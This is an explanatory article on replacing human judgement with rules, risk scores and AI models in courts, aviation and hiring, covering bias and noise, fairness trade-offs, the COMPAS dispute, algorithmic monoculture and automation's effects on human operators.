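# Replacing human judgement with AI in high-stakes decisions: effects on bias, error and accountability

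## Human bias, and what it means to hand a decision over

A high-stakes decision is one where a mistake can deprive someone of life, liberty, health or income. Pilots make such decisions when they choose whether to land in a storm, judges when they jail or release a defendant before trial, radiologists when they read a scan, and officials when they refuse a claim for benefits. People make these decisions inconsistently, in ways psychologists have documented for decades. One proposed remedy is to let a set of rules or a computer system make some or all of the decision. Airlines, carmakers, courts and welfare agencies have each done this to some degree, with systems that range from a printed points table to a neural network.

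Whether replacing human judgement with AI works as a remedy depends first on what is wrong with the human decisions. People usually call the problem "bias", but they use that word for at least three different faults.

### Three meanings of bias, and noise

Psychologists use "bias" to mean a habit of mind that pushes a person towards a wrong answer. In anchoring, a number that someone has just heard, such as the sentence a prosecutor asks for, pulls that person's own estimate towards it. Plan continuation bias is a pilot's tendency to press on with the original plan after conditions have changed.

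In statistics, bias is error that leans the same way across many decisions, so even a bathroom scale has a bias of two kilos if it reads two kilos heavy every morning. In law and journalism, the word often means a group disparity, which is a difference in decisions or error rates between social groups, whatever its cause. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly sorts bias in AI into human, statistical and systemic kinds.

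These faults can occur separately. Suppose prosecutors ask for too much in some cases and too little in others. Anchoring then leaves the average sentence roughly where it was and scatters the individual ones, so a thinking error has produced no statistical bias. A disparity, for its part, can arise with no prejudice in anyone's head. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, point out that risk scores leave out race but typically include age, and that Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white ones. (How to judge such a gap depends on which fairness measure one adopts, and some of the measures exclude each other.)

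Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on like cases, whether between people or within one person on different days. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates how it differs from bias with a shooting range, where a biased team's shots cluster tightly away from the bull's-eye and a noisy team's shots land all over the target. A court is noisy if one judge gives a month for an offence and a colleague gives seven years, but nobody can detect this from one ruling. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* (Nesterak), Kahneman argues that organisations overlook noise because it shows up only in statistics, whereas people can tell a causal story about a biased decision.

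### How the two kinds of error add up

Bias and noise both make decisions inaccurate, and a short formula gives the contribution of each. Take the error in each decision, square it, and average the squares over many decisions. Leaving aside unpredictable chance, which no decision-maker can remove, the result is

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error and noise is the spread (the standard deviation) of the errors around that average. The proof takes two lines. Write each error as b + d, with b the average error and d the amount by which this particular decision departs from it. The square is b² + 2bd + d², and since the departures average out to zero, the middle term vanishes when one averages over all the decisions.

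Suppose a group of judges hands down sentences that are 2 months too long on average, with a standard deviation of 6 months. Their mean squared error is 2² + 6² = 40. A rule that is always 3 months too long has a mean squared error of 3² + 0² = 9. The rule is more biased than the judges but far more accurate by this measure, and it would remain more accurate until its bias reached about 6.3 months, the square root of 40. Evidence that a rule makes fewer errors is therefore not evidence that it is less biased.

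Under the rule, however, the average defendant serves a month longer than before. The rule could also hide a disparity. If its sentences were 6 months too long for half of the defendants and exactly right for the other half, the average squared error would be 18, still less than half the judges' score. A court that looked only at total error would adopt this rule and give everyone in one group an extra six months.

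The calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that squaring is the right way to weigh errors. Squaring counts large errors much more than small ones (one error of 12 months counts as much as four of 6 months), and it treats a sentence that is too long as exactly as bad as one that is too short by the same amount, which many people would dispute. The second is that there is a correct answer to measure errors from. A weather forecast can be checked against the actual weather, but nobody can look up the correct prison sentence.

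### The evidence on human decision-makers

Noise, unlike bias, can be measured without knowing the correct answer. In a noise audit, an organisation gives the same realistic test case to many employees who do interchangeable work, asks each for a precise figure, and looks at how far the figures differ. Kahneman and his co-authors ran one with insurance underwriters. According to Nesterak, the executives expected variability of about 10% and the audit found closer to 55%. Such an audit cannot show which underwriter was right, but most of them must have been wrong, since each case has only one correct price.

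US immigration courts provide something close to a natural experiment on real cases, because in principle each court assigns asylum cases to its judges at random. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 decisions that 225 immigration judges made over four and a half years. In Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. If those two judges drew comparable cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83 of every 100 Colombian applicants.

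The pattern has lasted. TRAC, a nonprofit project that analyses government records, reported in *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) that denial rates among San Francisco's 50 judges ran from 1.3% to 91.6%. Its *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) put grant rates at the same court between 4.8% and 97.1%. Each range compares only the two most extreme judges, who will tend to be further apart on a larger bench. Some judges also handle specialised dockets, so their cases are not randomly assigned. But TRAC counts only judges with at least 100 decisions, so chance differences in the cases they receive cannot plausibly account for gaps of 90 percentage points.

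Consistent decisions can still be inaccurate. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges denied 94% of the asylum cases they decided in June 2026. The government had replaced much of the bench, but denial rates also rose among the judges who stayed. Of 130 who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and the rise averaged 33 percentage points. Case mix and policy also affect these rates, so the shift does not prove that judges erred in either year. But judges who deny nearly every case cannot differ much in their decisions, so they would do well in a noise audit even if they were refusing thousands of people with valid claims.

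Pilots provide the clearest example of a thinking error that leans in one direction, towards continuing with a plan. Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes, reporting a NASA study for the Flight Safety Foundation in 2006, found this "plan continuation bias" in at least nine of 19 airline accidents. One was Southwest Airlines Flight 1455, which approached Burbank, California, too high and too fast in March 2000. At 1,000 feet above the touchdown elevation, where company procedure required a stable approach, the aircraft was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. An automatic system repeatedly sounded the warnings "sink rate" and "pull up", but the captain continued the approach. The aircraft touched down at 182 knots, more than 40 above the target, and ran through a blast fence and across a street. The captain later told investigators he had no idea the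 speed was so high. Berman and Dismukes think almost any experienced crew in the same position would be vulnerable to similar errors.

Older accidents support the same conclusion. In *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, Orasanu and Martin (1998) reviewed 37 accidents in which US investigators had named crew behaviour as a cause. The investigators had found tactical decision errors in 25 of them. According to SKYbrary's *Plan Continuation Bias*, almost 75% of those errors consisted of carrying on with the plan. Orasanu and Martin list ambiguous cues, underestimated risk, conflict between safety and punctuality, and a failure to think through the consequences as likely contributors.

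The accident studies also give the best reason for caution about their own numbers. A crash does not prove that the decision before it was bad, because one aircraft may land safely in the same windshear that brings down the next. Accident files leave out the many crews that continued and landed safely. *Why Do We Forgo the Go-Around?* (Smith, Jamieson and Curtis, 2013) reports that crews fail to break off the landing in 97% of unstable approaches. The accident studies can therefore show what kind of error precedes crashes, but not how often that error ends in one.

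Judges have also taken part in controlled experiments, usually by ruling on written cases in which the researchers vary one detail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list studies that found anchoring, hindsight bias and worse treatment of people from outside the judge's own group, and they note that court records with random or near-random assignment support some of these findings. Other research examines how little of the file judges use. In a 2001 experiment on bail by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, a simple rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants, so human judgement may already resemble a crude algorithm applied less consistently.

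The most famous finding in this field is one of the least reliable, and the case that human judgement is inconsistent is stronger without it. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso reported that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by its end, and about 65% again after a meal break. Many readers concluded that hunger makes judges harsher. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that the order of cases was not random, because boards tended to hear prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, at the end of a session. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner used simulations to show that judges who avoid starting long cases just before a break would produce part of the drop, because favourable rulings take longer.

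### From advice to delegation

An organisation can improve its decisions without handing them to a machine, by structuring how its people make them. CREST, a British centre for security research, summarises a 2025 review of 38 studies on reducing implicit bias in professional decisions, in which checklists, scoring rubrics and criteria fixed in advance worked more reliably than asking individuals to correct themselves. Most of those studies measured the effect immediately, so it is unclear how long it lasts. Structured human judgement is still a fair alternative to automation, and comparing a machine only with unaided people leaves it out.

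The mildest way to involve a machine is as a decision aid, a system that advises while a person still decides. The warning system on Flight 1455 was one. Another is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, used in American courts. It gives a judge a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and the judge may disregard it. A chime that sounds when a car drifts out of its lane is also a decision aid. A person who departs from what the machine advised or did has overridden it, as the Burbank crew did in a way that could have killed people. The opposite failure, following the machine against other available evidence, is called automation bias.

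In the next arrangement, the machine acts unless a person vetoes it. Automatic emergency braking stops a car when its sensors detect an imminent collision, and the driver can usually cancel it by steering or pressing the accelerator. Some Airbus autopilots fly collision-avoidance manoeuvres unless the pilot disconnects them. A veto is useful only to the extent that the person has the time and information to use it, and a driver may have less than a second.

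Federal sentencing in the United States is a close parallel that involves no computer. Sentencing guidelines that grew out of a 1984 law bound judges unless they could give an accepted reason to depart. In 2005 the guidelines became advisory. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise then returned roughly to its former level and that the judges were happier. The guidelines had a much weaker effect as advice than as a default.

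Under full delegation, nobody can veto the machine's decision, as in a driverless taxi with an empty front seat. In aviation, full delegation covers narrower functions, such as flight-control software that blocks pilot commands that would stall the aircraft. Criminal courts have not fully delegated decisions to risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that a human adjudicator still makes the final decision. Strictly, delegation begins one step before full delegation, with machines whose choices a person can veto but does not have to approve before they take effect.

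Which evidence is relevant depends on how much of the decision is handed over. A risk score may predict reoffending fairly well and still do no better than judges. It may beat judges in a simulation but change nothing as advice if they ignore it. A judge may also know facts that the algorithm doesn't, and full delegation would lose them.

### Rules, scores, learned models and language models

The terms "algorithm" and "AI" cover tools with little in common. The simplest is a fixed rule that people write down in advance. One example is the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up points for a few visible signs. Kahneman credits it with almost completely removing noise among physicians.

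The weights in a statistical score come from past records. The PSA uses nine factors. Its designers appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and rounded them to whole numbers so that officials could add them up easily. COMPAS, a commercial score long disputed over racial fairness, seems to work in a similar way, though its seller publishes little about it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk tools now in use around the world are of this older statistical type, whatever their sellers call them.

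In machine learning, a computer tries many formulas on past data and keeps the one with the smallest prediction error. That formula is often too complicated for a person to follow. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one machine-learning system in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Such systems are probably rare because the method gains most from rich data such as images, sound and text, while a defendant's record reduces to a few entries for age, charges and previous convictions. Machine learning is the norm in driverless cars and scan-reading software, which work on images.

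Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a form of machine learning trained on large amounts of text. Unlike a points table, they can take in a whole case file and write a decision with reasons. Much of the evidence on replacing human judgement predates them and concerns fixed rules and simple statistics. Some, including the best-known work on bail, concerns other kinds of machine learning, and only the newest studies test language models as decision-makers. The older results do not necessarily apply to language models, especially the results on noise. A points table always gives the same answer to the same facts, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give different rulings on the same file. Its ruling can also change when the file is reworded without altering the facts.

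## Theory: when replacing a person reduces error, and when it cannot

Replacing a judge with a points table removes noise, but it also loses any unrecorded information the judge noticed. The replacement reduces error if removing the noise helps more than losing that information hurts, and simple algebra makes this comparison exact.

### The condition for replacement

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use the same notation for the judge and the machine. Both predict an outcome Y, such as whether a released defendant will miss a court date. The machine's prediction, f(X), depends on X, the recorded facts about the defendant. The judge's prediction, g(X, U, ε), also depends on private information U, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, and on irrelevant or nearly irrelevant cues ε, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue.

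Now imagine an ideal predictor that has both X and U and makes the best possible use of them. It still errs, because some of what people do is chance. Any other predictor's mean squared error is the ideal predictor's error plus the average squared distance between its predictions and the ideal ones. (As with bias and noise, the middle term averages out to zero, here because the ideal predictor's errors are pure chance.) The judge's distance from the ideal comes from misusing X and U and from reacting to ε. The machine's distance comes from lacking U and from any misuse of X. Replacement therefore reduces error when

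judge's misuse of X and U + effect of irrelevant cues > value of U + machine's misuse of X

where each term is an average squared distance. If the machine uses X well, the last term is small, and replacement helps whenever the judge's mistakes cost more than the loss of U.

Suppose that some defendants look identical on paper and that 30% of them will miss court. Half have a relative who will drive them there, and 10% of that half will miss it, compared with 50% of the others. The judge learns about the relative at the hearing, but the machine has no data on this. It therefore gives everyone a 30% risk, which is 20 percentage points from the ideal prediction in every case. This missing information adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the machine's mean squared error. If irrelevant cues scatter the judge's predictions around the ideal ones with a standard deviation of 15 points, they add 0.15² = 0.0225 to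 the judge's error, and the judge predicts better than the machine. At 25 points they add 0.0625, and the machine predicts better. At 20 points the two predict equally well.

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, states the condition for decisions rather than predictions, so the decision-maker's aims also matter. Replacing a judge can correct prediction mistakes and can lose the judge's private information, but it also replaces the judge's priorities with the policymaker's, which may differ. A judge who gives more weight to avoiding needless detention than the legislature does will release more people without mispredicting anything. Overruling that judge is an improvement only if the legislature's view should prevail.

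The inequality can also hold for some kinds of case and not others, so an organisation might do best by automating only some of its decisions. In Rambachan's estimates for New York, automating only the decisions on defendants with very high or very low predicted risk never did worse than the judges, but automating every decision sometimes did.

In principle, a judge who receives the machine's prediction as advice could do better than both the machine and an unaided judge, by overriding it only when U justifies doing so. But people cannot easily tell U from ε in their own thinking, so a defendant's nervousness may feel informative when it isn't. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An organisation can also reduce the advantage U gives a judge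 by recording it. Once a clerk asks every defendant about transport to court, for example, the relative with a car becomes part of X.

### How bias survives the replacement

The inequality assumes that the machine's designers know Y. Usually they have a proxy target, a measurable quantity that the algorithm predicts in place of what the decision is about. Bail and parole scores are meant to predict crime, but designers fit them to rearrests or new convictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes go unreported and that the number recorded also depends on how much a district spends on policing. They trust studies of missed court dates more, which courts record regardless of what the police do.

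If 30% of released defendants in each of two districts commit another crime, but police arrest 60% of those offenders in the first district and 30% in the second, the recorded reoffending rates will be 18% and 9%. Even the best possible predictor of rearrest will rate people from the first district as twice as risky, although they are equally likely to offend. Checking the predictions against later arrests would not reveal this error, because the same police make those arrests. The problem also arises outside criminal justice. The designers of an American healthcare algorithm, for instance, used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were.

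Statisticians have methods for recovering the real target from an imperfect proxy. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) show that existing methods become unreliable when the decision changes the outcome, such as when detention prevents the crime that a score is meant to predict. They propose a method that handles both problems together.

Skewed records can also distort the inputs. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, work out how this happens in linear scores, which add up weighted inputs and are the type courts use most often. They compare defendants of different races who would behave the same way if released. The racial gap in these defendants' scores is the average gap in each input multiplied by that input's weight, summed over all inputs. Suppose each conviction adds 4 points, and Black defendants average half a conviction more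 than white defendants who would behave identically, because police and prosecutors treated them more harshly in the past. Their scores would be 2 points higher on average for that reason alone.

In data from New York City, Arnold and colleagues found such gaps in all the common inputs they examined on criminal history and the current charge. Nearly all of the gaps raised Black defendants' scores. A conventional algorithm rated Black defendants 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, riskier than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Nobody observes how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers estimated that potential from the records of lenient judges who were assigned cases more or less at random.

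A human judge who reads the same criminal record has the same skewed information. The skew is therefore a reason to doubt that replacing the judge with AI removes a disparity, but it is not by itself a reason to expect the judge to do better.

### Why deleting race or sex does not cure it

The conviction example never used race as an input, so deleting race from the data would not change the extra convictions, their weight or the resulting 2 points. Other inputs can also stand in for the deleted attribute. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give ZIP codes and age as examples. A designer could delete these stand-ins too, but age and criminal history also help predict risk, so the score would become less accurate for everyone.

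Deleting a variable can even create a bias. Suppose that among defendants with a certain record, 50% of men and 30% of women reoffend, and that men make up 80% of the group. A score that leaves out sex gives everyone the average risk, 46%, which overstates each woman's risk by 16 points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research which found that ignoring sex can overstate women's risk in this way.

The remedy that Arnold and colleagues propose requires data on race, which deletion would remove. They estimate how much of each input reflects race among equally risky defendants, subtract that part, and build the score from what remains. In New York this closed the gap. The new score's mean squared error was also 12.1% lower than the conventional score's, which they attribute to their correction for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. The new score's legal standing is unclear. Because it uses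 race explicitly, it may break American rules against treating people differently by race, but the conventional score may break rules against practices with unequal effects.

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows in a formal model that when a machine's predictions take effect directly, leaving out the protected attribute reduces the disparity between people who are alike in every other recorded respect. This aim is narrower than treating equally risky people alike, because it takes the other records at face value. The result can change when a person makes the final decision. In the paper's laboratory experiment, predictions that used information about gender reduced the average gender disparity in people's decisions. One possible reason is that people who receive a prediction that ignores gender adjust for gender themselves, and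 may adjust too far.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues reach a more permissive conclusion in a theoretical paper on regulation. If regulators can inspect the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, they can let firms use any characteristic that helps prediction, and discrimination will still be lower than if people made all the decisions. They present this as a baseline whose assumptions critics can challenge. The disclosure requirement is demanding, and the seller of COMPAS, for example, does not come close to meeting it.

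### Why fair scores conflict

Arnold and colleagues concede that a score corrected by their method will generally remain biased under some other definition of fairness. This follows arithmetically when groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 50% of group A and 20% of group B will reoffend. In both groups, a score flags as high risk 70% of the people who will reoffend, and 70% of its flags are correct. The score then wrongly flags 30% of the people in group A who will not reoffend (150 of 500), compared with 7.5% in group B (60 of 800).

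| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (70% of those who will) | 350 | 140 |
| All flags (70% of them correct) | 500 | 200 |
| False alarms | 150 | 60 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False alarms as a share of those who will not | 30% | 7.5% |

A person in group A who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a similar person in group B. This gap arises because group A has more reoffenders, not because the score has a hidden defect. The score flags more people in group A, and the same share of flags is wrong in both groups. Group A therefore has more wrong flags, spread over fewer people who would not have reoffended.

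Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. If p is the share of a group who will reoffend (its base rate), PPV the share of flags that are correct, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B reoffend. In both groups, 70% of the people a risk score flags go on to reoffend, and the score flags 70% of those who reoffend. The false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders the score flags, equals the odds of reoffending, times the ratio of false to correct flags, times the share of reoffenders flagged. That is 1 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 30% for group A and 1/4 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 7.5% for group B. If two groups reoffend at different rates but the same share of flagged people reoffend in each, the groups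 cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the score makes no false alarms or never flags a reoffender.

A designer can choose which equality to give up, but each choice has a drawback. If group A's false-alarm rate were cut to 7.5% while 70% of flags stayed correct, the score would catch only 17.5% of group A's reoffenders. Raising group B's false-alarm rate to 30% instead would mean flagging another 180 people who would not reoffend, and only 37% of group B's flags would then be correct.

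Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that a score expressing a probability can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups being compared have equal base rates. The first condition is that the score is calibrated in each group, so that of the people who score 40%, about 40% reoffend. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders do too.

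The proof uses the average score of reoffenders, a, and that of non-reoffenders, b. If the score is calibrated, its average over the whole group equals the base rate, p, so pa + (1 − p)b = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)b = p(1 − a). If two groups have the same a and b but different base rates, the equation can hold in both only when a = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the proof applies equally to risk estimates made by people and by algorithms. Replacing a court's judges with an algorithm therefore doesn't create this conflict and cannot remove it, although a written score makes it much easier to see.

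### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case began in May 2016, when the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica examined scores from COMPAS, which a company then called Northpointe sold to American courts. The reporters compared scores given to defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with the defendants' criminal records over the following two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported that the score was right about equally often for both races, 59% of the time for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. But Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating, and white defendants who did reoffend were nearly twice as likely as Black ones to have a low-risk rating. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) added that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk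 prediction even after adjusting for criminal history, later offending, age and gender.

Northpointe replied that the reporters had used the wrong test. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk, about the same share of each race went on to reoffend. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the score because it was calibrated, meaning that a given score indicated about the same risk for each race. This matters because a judge can act only on the score. If a 7 meant a higher risk for white defendants than for Black ones, judges would have a reason to read the scores differently by race.

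ProPublica's side has the equally direct argument that a defendant who would not have reoffended has done nothing to deserve a higher chance of a false alarm, and that other people's offending is a poor reason for imposing one. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk flag adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the gap in false alarm rates produces a proportional gap in average punishment. With the rates of 30% and 7.5% above and a flag that adds 12 months, people in group A who would not reoffend serve 2.7 months more on average than their counterparts in group B.

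Both sides had described COMPAS correctly. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new offence on record. Even if COMPAS's flags had been equally reliable for both groups and had caught the same share of reoffenders in each, that difference alone would have made the false alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders. Chouldechova found that no cut-off for "high risk" would eliminate the imbalance entirely.

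But the statistics behind each argument have weaknesses. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data-processing mistake that had inflated ProPublica's overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changed the false alarm and miss rates the reporters had relied on, but it did change the share of flags that were correct, which was Northpointe's measure. Calibration is also a weak guarantee. The review *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) describes how a designer can deliberately ignore information and still produce a calibrated score, and compares this to redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. If 20% of borrowers in a district default, a lender that gives everyone there a risk of 20% has a calibrated score, even if many of those borrowers are safe.

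The base rates of 51% and 39% are a deeper source of uncertainty because they come from criminal records, which are only a proxy for offending. If police were more likely to detect offences by Black defendants, the gap in base rates that causes the conflict would partly reflect policing, and the Broward data cannot show how much. The theorem would still be true, but it would be a weak justification for an imbalance that better measurement could partly remove.

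### When many institutions make the same mistake

The calculations so far have compared one decision-maker with one machine. When many institutions adopt the same machine, their mistakes fall on the same people. Suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model's decisions, the chance is 10%. Either way, a suitable person who applies to all ten receives one wrongful rejection on average, and an audit of any single employer would find the same 10% error rate.

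Noise between institutions therefore gives people some protection, because someone misjudged by one employer can apply to another. A defendant at a bail hearing cannot choose a different judge. With a correlated error, every defendant with a certain kind of record gets the same wrong treatment in every court that uses the tool.

Institutions can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same model, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate ranking that is identical for both firms. Under fairly general conditions,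 there is a level of accuracy for the shared ranking at which each firm does best to use it, whatever the other does, but together they hire worse people than if both had kept their recruiters.

This happens because the firm that chooses second gets the next name on a list whose errors have already affected the first choice. A separate recruiter would have assessed the remaining candidates afresh. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. The loss can occur without a sudden shock, whereas earlier warnings about shared algorithms concerned such shocks, by analogy with a disease that wipes out a single crop.

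The loss may, however, be very small. Suppose two firms hire from three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0, and the imperfect rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those the paper considers. If recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time, neither firm gains by going back to its recruiter. The two hires are worth an average total of 2.47 with the algorithm and 2.48 with the recruiters, a loss of less than half a percent. An algorithm much more accurate than the recruiters would produce no loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the worst possible loss in a related model of hiring, concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave threat to overall welfare in such markets. It leaves the question open for other models.

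### How often language models err together

Institutions that buy different language models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models in general, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

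Some of this agreement may reflect faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions on which all 37 models in its sample were marked wrong. It found cases in which the models agreed because the question or its official answer was flawed.

Newer models show the same tendency on legal questions. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got an item wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of items, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of items. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time, so most of the expected benefit of voting was lost.

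Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues had a model grade other models' answers. It overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake itself.

They also simulated hiring by having 20 language models score 60 real CVs against real job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top-scoring quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used varied models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen independently at random. If every firm used the same model for the same job, the figure would be 75%. Some excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, so not every exclusion is an error.

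Other results from the simulation favour shared models. When each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model, because the few applicants it favoured had several offers to choose from. Sharing a model also reduced the disadvantage of people who could send only a few applications. Firms in this market did best with the latest model from each of several companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

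None of these measurements includes a matching figure for people. Human errors are also correlated, since judges share training and habits of mind, and plan continuation bias has affected many flight crews. Comparing machines with perfectly independent people therefore exaggerates what would be lost by replacing them.

### What theory cannot settle

The inequality shows which quantities to compare, but not their values. A caseworker may learn much more from months of visits to a family than a judge does from a short bail hearing, but we cannot work out from theory how much either one knows or how well they use it. The same machine could therefore reduce error in one court and increase it in another.

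Rambachan proves that, without further assumptions, nobody can show from records of past decisions that a judge is making systematic mistakes. If judges may care about every characteristic of a defendant for its own sake, or if jailed defendants might have behaved in any way after release, some set of aims and private information will make any pattern of decisions look rational. To make the claim testable, he assumes that certain facts, such as earlier missed court dates, affect only a judge's estimate of the risk. He also uses the decisions of lenient judges to put limits on how jailed defendants could have behaved if released. Under these assumptions, at least 20% of the New York judges he tested made systematic mistakes. A critic who thinks judges also punish defendants for earlier missed court dates would reject the first assumption and therefore the estimate.

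## Laboratory and flight-simulator experiments

Theory does not settle how much private information people have or how well they use it. Experiments can measure some of this, because the researcher knows the right answers and controls what the person and the machine each see. Researchers have compared people with formulas, given people machines as assistants and, more recently, replaced a judge or doctor with a language model.

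### People against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a trained clinician or a formula makes better predictions from the same facts about a person. Grove and Meehl define the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over informally, perhaps with colleagues at a case conference. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction. A points table and a neural network are both mechanical in this sense.

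*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is the best-known summary of the evidence. It pooled the results of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than people. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, about half, neither was clearly better. An organisation that replaces its experts with a formula therefore runs little risk of worse predictions, but has no better than an even chance of a large improvement.

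Clinicians objected that many of these comparisons denied them their usual information. A psychologist at work meets the patient, notices things and asks follow-up questions, but a psychologist in an experiment may get only a file. When the psychologist and the algorithm get the same file, the study measures how well people combine recorded facts. It leaves out the main potential loss from replacing them, which is the information they would have gathered in person.

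The evidence partly supports this objection. Grove and Meehl counted only eight studies in which clinicians were more accurate than the formula. They attributed these results to chance and to the clinicians having more data, as one would expect if private information is sometimes useful. But extra information did not reliably help. In the 2000 meta-analysis, clinicians did relatively worse against the formula when the data included a clinical interview. Interviews give people many irrelevant cues along with the useful ones.

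Research on hiring and university admissions suggests dividing the work between people and formulas. Kuncel (2013) notes that people collect information well but are less good at combining it, and that using an equation at all matters more than the choice of equation. An employer could have interviewers rate each candidate on a few qualities and then use a formula to weight the ratings, which would reduce the influence of the interviewers' moods on the day.

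### What automation leaves people to do

In these contests either the person or the formula makes the whole prediction, but in a cockpit or a control room the machine does most of the work and a person handles what it cannot. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied industrial process control, argues in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them.

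She argues that designers who distrust the operator try to automate as much of the job as possible, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. In a passage quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018), she describes the tasks left to the operator as an arbitrary collection that the designer may have done little to support. These tend to be the difficult tasks, and the operator now has to do them without having done the easy ones first.

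The operator must also watch the machine and take over if it fails. People cannot keep their attention on an uneventful display for long. Taking over is hard because the operator has had little recent practice and usually has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong. The job therefore requires more skill than before, just when the operator has less. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling. Accident investigators have since described crews in this position.

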